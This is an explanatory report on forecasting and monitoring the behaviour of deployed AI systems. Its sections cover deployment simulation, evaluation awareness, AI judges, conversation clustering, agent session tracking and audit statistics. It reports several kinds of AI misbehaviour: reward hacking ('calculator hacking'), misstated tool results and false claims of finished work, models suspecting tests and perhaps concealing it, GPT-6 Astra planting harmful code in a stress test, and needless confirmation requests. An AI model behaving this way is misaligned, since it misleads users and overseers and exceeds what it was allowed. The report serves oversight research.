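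The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models frame their suspicions of being tested in different ways, which affect their behaviour differently, so one overall rate of suspicion is a poor target. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

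Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### Replaying real conversations

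Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to reduce all these problems by testing new models on real conversations, much as a hospital might run a new alert tool on last year's patient records. They call the method deployment simulation. A developer that uses it:

1. takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message;
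2. has the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product;
3. searches these answers for types of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before;
4. adds any new types to its list, fixes the instructions that an AI judge will use to recognise each type, and counts how often each one occurs;
5. applies the same judge and instructions to real conversations after release, and compares the results with the forecasts.

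The count in the fourth step is the forecast. If 25 of 100,000 simulated answers contain hateful content, the developer expects 25 per 100,000 in use. The developer doesn't have to invent prompts and can widen the coverage by simulating more conversations. But the new model writes only one answer in each conversation, so the method doesn't capture how users would adapt to the model. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

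The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The team used data only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only this part of the traffic.

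The team forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as sexual material or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine covered forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

The OpenAI team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the new forecasts, but the team did not complete them before the release. The team made its "forecasts" for the earlier versions in retrospect.

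### What the forecasts got right

Nine categories of disallowed content had a difficult-prompt test to compare with the simulation. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult-prompt tests correctly predicted 7 (54%). When the team included categories without such a test, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

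The comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage over the difficult-prompt tests. Three of the tests' six misses were in one category, extremism, where they found no unsafe answers from any version and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the tests. If small changes count too, they are 20 out of 27 and 16 out of 27.

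The simulation also forecasts actual rates, which the difficult-prompt tests cannot do without a statistical adjustment. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The real rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 answers, and with a range that wide, a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by separating common misbehaviours from rare ones. Using the figures Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous version, GPT-5.2. Five of the 20 categories show how the forecasts varied.

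| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. The rate tripled between versions, and the simulation forecast the new level almost exactly.

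### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did not beat a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as with the previous version, although the team had predicted that it would. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

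To score each forecast, the team used the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is correct:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N the number of answers checked and K the number that contained the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. Large errors on common misbehaviours affect the score most, so a few categories largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot from its accurate forecast for misstated tool results, but it lost more on the last two rows of the table.

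In categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the naive forecast of "no change" 8 times out of 11, compared with only 3 times out of 9 in the other categories. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes, which matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change. A "no change" forecast is also bound to look poor in categories selected because their rates changed.

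The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than those from the difficult-prompt tests in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The team does not treat this result as confirmation because it had to correct an error in the test-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones OpenAI completed before the release, gave a p-value of 0.13.

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the behaviour became three times as common, although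 the forecast had implied a large improvement.

To find the cause, the team ran the simulation again after the release, this time with the openings of GPT-5.4's own conversations. It could then make two comparisons:

- It compared the new simulated rates with GPT-5.4's real rates. The model and the type of conversation were the same, so a difference pointed to the simulated environment.
- It compared the simulated rates for GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's. The model and the environment were the same, so a difference pointed to a change in the conversations.

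The test environment accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in their software for generating answers, which differed from the real product's. They have since fixed this, but only new forecasts can show how much the fix helps.

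The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, did better with calculator hacking. The team ran the search retrospectively on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. The team knew of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

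### Can models tell the simulation from real use?

The team measured GPT-5.2's awareness of tests in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
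|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of ability | 99–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |
| Tests of alignment | about 100% | 1.2–27% | 62–76% |

The model recognised ordinary tests largely by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

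Li and colleagues found a bias that replaying conversations does not remove. Real sessions looked more or less test-like depending on which model had written the assistant's side. Which model it was explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and at least 8% even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did. The bias is a bigger concern for anyone who uses one pool of conversations to compare how readily different companies' models recognise tests.

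Coding agents are harder to simulate. One answer may involve hundreds of actions on files, websites and other software, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, then asked another model to identify the real session in pairs containing one real and one simulated session.

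At first, the other model mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The team then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were less reassuring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 cases and by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. But the simulated sessions were mistaken for real ones in 42.6% of pairs, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic.

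OpenAI cautions that the last figure is hard to compare because the original traffic came from a mix of models. It also found a similar drop in serious misbehaviour among tasks where neither model wrote that it suspected a test. But Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so it may have suspected a test without mentioning it. At least in coding work, newer models may be better than GPT-5.2 at recognising replayed real tasks as tests.

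### Repeating the study with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot normally see a developer's production traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers for 100,000 of these conversations.

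The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 (compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data). They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The forecasts are useful to an outsider with no better source, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. When given the old conversations, GPT-5.1 even produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

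Overall, the forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to tool use as they were elsewhere. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tool use. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the AI judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of how often models conceal their uncertainty became about three times worse.

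Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation is that a model's everyday behaviour predicts how it would act when the stakes are high. The other, which they consider more cautious, is that Petri's overall score partly reflects everyday faults. An OpenAI model judged all the answers and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking, but both judges could share that bias.

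Anyone can now make such forecasts for a publicly available model. Checking them still requires the real rates, and both sets of results here come from OpenAI.

### Could better tests replace monitoring?

Deployment simulation makes a developer more likely to find a fault before release, but it cannot replace monitoring because it runs on monitoring data. The first step needs recent conversations from a deployed system, and the fifth needs measurements of the new one after release. Without those measurements, OpenAI would not have known that its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, and could not have traced the error to the simulated environment. The naive forecast that did as well overall also consists of monitoring results. An organisation deploying its first system has no earlier monitoring data for either method.

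Rates can also change while a version is in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single version's period of use than between successive versions. Some of this may be due to changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions during that period, but a single forecast made before release would miss the variation whatever its cause. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation alongside monitoring of training and internal use, and puts tests for known risks under a separate heading.

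Stress tests, which put a model in difficult or dangerous situations, remain better than simulations at finding rare and severe failures. OpenAI's simulations cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

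The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a stress test to look for such a failure in GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as trying to plant harmful code in an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often identified the exercise as a possible simulation, and the Institute could not tell how much this affected the result. Stress tests can therefore cover situations that ordinary chat traffic would rarely, if ever, contain, but they are somewhat less realistic.

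New features are another reason to keep stress tests. If a new version adds a tool, old conversations contain no requests to use it. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could include extra conversations on risky subjects in future simulations and then correct for their number. If such conversations make up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, the developer would count each failure in them as one-fiftieth of a failure. Sampling this way would improve estimates of rare failures, provided that some past conversation resembles the one that will cause the failure.

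Many deployers will never have enough traffic or staff to run such a simulation. For common types of misbehaviour, they can use the rates they measured with the previous version as a reasonable forecast for the next one, which takes almost no work if they have kept the records.

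## How is a deployed system watched in practice?

The previous version's error rates offer an easy way to forecast how a new version will perform, but someone has to measure them first. Most records of a system in use don't include error counts, because nobody has compared the outputs with correct answers. Organisations therefore combine several sources of information.

| Source | Good at finding | Tends to miss | Main cost |
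|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Outages, delays, sudden changes in inputs or outputs | Wrong answers that look normal | Joining records from separate systems |
| Ratings and complaints | Faults that annoy people | Faults that people don't notice | Users' patience |
| Incident reports | Serious harm outside the system | Minor or widely spread harm | Time to investigate |
| Random expert checks | The ordinary error rate | Rare errors | Expert time |
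| Silent running | Differences between two versions | Errors that both versions make | Running two versions at once |
| Release to a few users | How people respond to a new version | Rare or slow failures | Risk to those users |
| AI judges | Faults in very large volumes of text | Faults the judge can't recognise | Computing, and expert labels to check the judge |
| Clustering of conversations | Patterns across many users | Single cases | Some risk to privacy |

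### Logs

A log is an automatic record of what a system received, what it produced and when. For the imagined hospital tool, the log would hold each patient's vital signs, the score, the time of any alert and the nurse's response. Staff could use it to notice within minutes that the laboratory feed had stopped or that alerts had doubled, but they could not tell whether an alert was right until someone added what happened to the patient.

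Rao and colleagues report that the parts of a large system often keep separate logs, which makes it hard to trace a single request. Logs may also contain personal data that an organisation cannot lawfully share without consent. When employees use a personal account to ask an AI service work questions, their employer may have no record of it.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested how much a hospital can learn about AI products without correct answers to compare their output against. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images at two trusts in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Their software tracked whether new images resembled earlier ones, how often each product reported each finding, and how often human readers accepted the product's output. The images that differed from earlier ones mostly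 had quality problems staff could fix, and the outputs stayed stable for most findings.

The readers' behaviour was more interesting. Over ten sessions in three months, agreement with the products stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suggest that automation bias was developing at the second trust, meaning that readers were accepting the output with too little scrutiny. But the readers may simply have learnt when to trust the product, and an agreement rate cannot separate the two explanations. (Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.)

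The study also lost some data because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team extracted the second trust's data too late. The findings on images and outputs therefore come from one trust. A short retention period protects patients' privacy, but a hospital that notices a problem two months later can no longer examine the raw data.

### Ratings and complaints

Most chat products let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users do so, and earlier research suggesting that frequent rating requests make people less satisfied. A participant in workshops that Rao and colleagues ran said that pop-up surveys are also biased because the people who answer them tend to be unhappy.

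Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, looked for feedback that people give without being asked. They studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant and had rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. A language model scored the tone of each message that followed an answer, and detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of all turns. Its labels matched those of two human readers 75% of the time. Nam and colleagues recommend the method for finding conversations worth reading but warn against using it to measure quality, since people can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased by a subtly wrong one.

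Users often show no visible reaction when an AI system fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. The model identified failures in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these cases and clearly signalled one in 12%. The rest were mixed. In one common pattern, called the confidence trap, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

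The 79% figure overstates how often people overlook a fault. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because the test used only single exchanges.

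Even at 50%, a company that relied on complaints would miss about half of the failures in longer conversations. It would also struggle to compare different uses of its product. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where people can run the code and see it break. A low complaint rate for medical questions may only mean that users cannot check the answers.

### Incident reports

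An incident report describes a single event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Some reports are voluntary, and others are required by law. They can reveal harm that never appears in a system's own records, such as an injury that happens weeks after the system gives bad advice.

Public databases of AI incidents include the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Rao and colleagues found that each database applies its own criteria, and one of their workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may go unreported because no individual can see it.

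Reports also don't show how often a tool was used. If a hospital receives ten reports about a tool one year and twenty the next, the tool may have become worse, the hospital may have used it with more patients, or staff may have become better at reporting. An organisation can investigate the cause of each reported fault, but it needs another method to learn how common the fault is.

### Reading a random sample

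Radiology shows why that other method may have to involve people reading randomly chosen cases. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI could report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Under the proposal, AI would report the X-rays it found normal, and radiologists would read the rest. UK rules currently prohibit this because a person must sign off every report, although a product from the company Oxipit has European approval for such use.

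Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity exceeded 99% when the threshold was set to suit this task, while specificity ranged from 28% to 67%. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 4,000 of them abnormal, and uses a product with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports "normal" | 40 | 3,000 | 3,040 |
| AI sends to a radiologist | 3,960 | 3,000 | 6,960 |
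| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

While radiologists read every X-ray, the hospital can find the 40 misses by comparing the two sets of reports. This comparison, called a discrepancy audit, adds little work because the radiologists are already reading the X-rays. Once the AI reports alone, nobody looks at those 3,040 X-rays. The radiologists still see the 3,000 false alarms, so the mistakes the hospital notices all make the product look too cautious. The hospital finds a miss only if the patient gets worse and someone goes back to the old image. Nash and colleagues doubt that adverse-event reports would fill this gap, because staff typically report few problems with medical devices.

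They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. If they read 300 of the 3,040, they would expect to find about four of the 40 misses, which would use up a tenth of the reading time saved. The selection has to be random for the result to apply to all 3,040. If doctors chose the images that worried them, they might find more misses, but they could not work out the overall rate. The method is weak at detecting rare errors. If there were only four misses in total, a random sample of 300 would contain none about two times in three.

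Expert verdicts also contain errors. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google, notes that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and what counts as normal might differ between a healthy young adult and an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. Some apparent misses would therefore be disagreements about the definition. The auditor also needs to see why the doctor requested the X-ray, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

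Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal or difficult images will forget what normal looks like, and that trainees will never learn it. Having them read the sample of X-rays the AI classified as normal could also help with both problems.

### Silent running and staged release

An organisation can also compare a new version with the old one before everyone depends on it. In silent running, or a shadow trial, the new version receives copies of the real inputs, but staff see only the old version's output. Suppose a hospital does this for 1,000 patients and the two versions agree on 940. Experts can examine the other 60 to find out which version is better. This review won't reveal patients whom both versions missed, so it doesn't replace checking a random sample. The hospital also can't learn whether nurses would respond to the new alerts, because no nurse sees them.

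For assistants and agents, silent running is much like OpenAI's deployment simulation and has the same limits. Users respond only to the old version's answers, and the developer has to block or simulate the new version's actions. Running both versions also roughly doubles the computing power needed during the trial.

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users, such as one ward or 1% of accounts, and widens access if the results are good. This lets the organisation see how people respond. If it chooses the accounts at random, it can attribute a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would explain to the new version, but if it starts with the keenest ward, the difference may be due to the staff. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend silent trials, pilots or staged releases before a health product reaches everyone, allowing for the time people need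 to learn it.

A small release limits the harm a fault can do, but it also limits the evidence that the fault exists. If an assistant handles a million conversations a day, a 1% release covers 10,000 of them. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about once every ten days. If the company widens the release after a week, there is roughly an even chance that the fault has not yet appeared.

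### AI judges and unknown faults

Experts might read a few hundred answers a week, but a popular assistant produces millions a day, so developers have AI judges read production traffic. They usually give the judge a written description of a fault and count how often it occurs, as OpenAI did when it checked its forecasts. This method works only for faults somebody has already described.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published by OpenAI in January, describes a way to look for the others. It starts from the idea that people react, sometimes without realising it, when an assistant fails them. The method has three stages:

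1. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and look for those in which the user's mood worsens.
2. For each one, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It writes a diagnosis, with quotations as evidence and a description of the effect on the user.
3. The models group similar diagnoses and summarise each group, so that staff can see which faults recur.

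Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan reports this ratio but not the underlying rates. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of these would, so a worsening mood helps narrow the search but is only weak evidence of a violation. OpenAI uses mood only to decide where to look and does not train its models to improve it, which is sensible because a model could learn to keep people cheerful by flattering them.

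In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. The judge concluded that ChatGPT should have asked a question or chosen a reversible method. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without the user's reply.

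In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to polish messages that begged someone for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but then wrote the message. The judge identified a common pattern in romance scams, although it had selected the conversation for the wrong reason, having misattributed the distress in the draft messages to the user. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

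OpenAI checked the method by comparing models whose differences it already knew. Without being told what to expect, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences, but weaker evidence that they can find faults nobody knows about.

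Sheahan also tested the OpenAI models o1, o3 and GPT-5 as judges. The test set combined real conversations with ones in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts had labelled how serious each fault was, and the judges rated severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ratings and had the highest F1 score, followed by o3 and then o1. The improvement came mainly from higher sensitivity. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, but less than using a stronger model. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this work.

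Those scores probably overstate how well the judges would do on real traffic, which contains a smaller share of faults than the test set did. Where faults are rarer, a smaller share of a judge's flags will be right, as with the hospital tool on a ward where few patients deteriorate. GPT-5 also judged some answers it had written itself. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour their own outputs and longer answers, and recommend using a judge from a different family of models.

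A search that starts from conversations where the user's mood worsens will also miss the confidence trap, in which the user leaves satisfied with a wrong answer. Sheahan reports that judges found some faults users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where something had already upset the user.

An AI judge that doesn't see the user's reaction can miss faults that the user noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had pointed out a fault. They had a model revise the faulty answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. The comment raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then asked a strong AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the comment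 had fixed the fault. The judge preferred the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

Those two figures are shaky, because another AI judge decided which answers counted as fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's. The researchers also ran a cleaner test, in which they damaged good answers on purpose and so knew what was wrong. In that test, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. It could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases were not all wrong choices. A further experiment suggests that the large model judges less accurately when it needs help to fix the problem itself. It was right 88% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, but 72% on problems it could fix only with a user's comment.

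A developer that replaces complaints with AI judges would therefore lose information. It is better to show the judges what users wrote next, as OpenAI does. The developer also needs experts to label a sample of the same conversations, to learn how often the judges are wrong and to correct their counts.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

A judge examines one conversation at a time, so it can miss a pattern that is visible only across many. Staff could look for such patterns themselves, but people tell assistants about their health, their work and their relationships. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool to find patterns without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

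1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle.
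4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details. A further check by a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains some.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing down to narrow ones such as dark comedy, and analysts explore the result on a map.

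Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no clusters with private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found a group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other safety checks, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful.

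The minimum cluster size protects privacy by hiding anything rare. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic therefore applies the strongest privacy protections only when it uses Clio for research. For safety investigations, it turns off the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

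Outside researchers have questioned even those protections. *Urania* (2025) calls them heuristic, because they depend partly on how well a language model follows its instructions, and nobody can state exactly what they guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. *Urania* proposes a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what the tool publishes. In its basic form, the limit is:

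P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, including one person can make any given result at most about 11% more likely, so an outsider can infer very little about whether that person is in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more random noise, which obscures small clusters first.

Clio has since been renamed Anthropic Insights. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, use it for their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups wrote the questions but received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.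 They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. Anthropic's staff had already checked every cluster by hand, so the test covered the software and the manual review together. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will hide more of the unusual uses.

Privacy also makes errors harder to catch, because researchers cannot read the conversations behind a strange result. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will name a fault every time. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. The groups had first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some questions that worked on those more casual chats failed on conversations with Claude.

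Anthropic also warns against using a cluster's size to measure how common something is, since two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. A developer can use clustering to discover a fault, but needs a judge with a fixed definition to count how often it occurs.

### Following an agent through many steps

An agent's final answer reveals little about how the agent got there. The agent may report that a task is finished without mentioning that it deleted a file on the way. Its steps can also look harmless individually. For example, an agent might open a customer's record, visit a website and fill in a form, and only someone who saw all three steps in order would notice that it had leaked the record. Whoever monitors an agent therefore needs to see the whole session, including the user's goal, the agent's permissions, each action and its result, and any human approvals.

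Developers often lack a full view of how their models are used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude's own classifications suggest that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, that a person was involved in some way in 73%, and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Anthropic could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same session or see whether a person reviewed the work later. It also could not always tell whether an action was real, and believes that many apparent data thefts were tests.

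Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, and this allowed it to measure things that have no equivalent for single answers:

- **Working time.** Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.
- **Approval.** New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.
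- **Interruptions.** New users stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt the agent more because they stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that the agent is getting worse. The reasons people interrupt are more informative than the total. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

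Whether a deployer counts individual steps or whole sessions also matters more for agents than for chat. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, a session of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A sample of tool calls gives one session of 500 calls as much weight as 500 sessions of one call each. A deployer that wants to know how often its agent fails customers should count sessions, although reading long ones takes a lot of work. Anthropic has since used its privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

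An agent can do damage before anyone reads the log, so for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer, some of the checking has to happen before the agent acts. This can be done through limited permissions, human approval or a pause by the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

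## How can a real decline be detected when correct answers are late or missing?

Counts of wrong alerts, faulty answers or failed agent sessions will rise and fall by chance from week to week. They also depend on correct answers, which may take months to arrive or require an expert's time. Several calculations can help staff tell a real decline from chance, and most need only a spreadsheet.

### Ruling out a rare fault

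Suppose experts read n randomly chosen answers and find no serious faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the experts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To rule out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the experts need to check about 30,000 cases without finding a fault, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. Smaller samples can only rule out higher rates. If radiologists read 300 of the 3,040 chest X-rays that an AI product had reported as normal and found no misses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 30 missed patients. If the experts find one fault in n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000 cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

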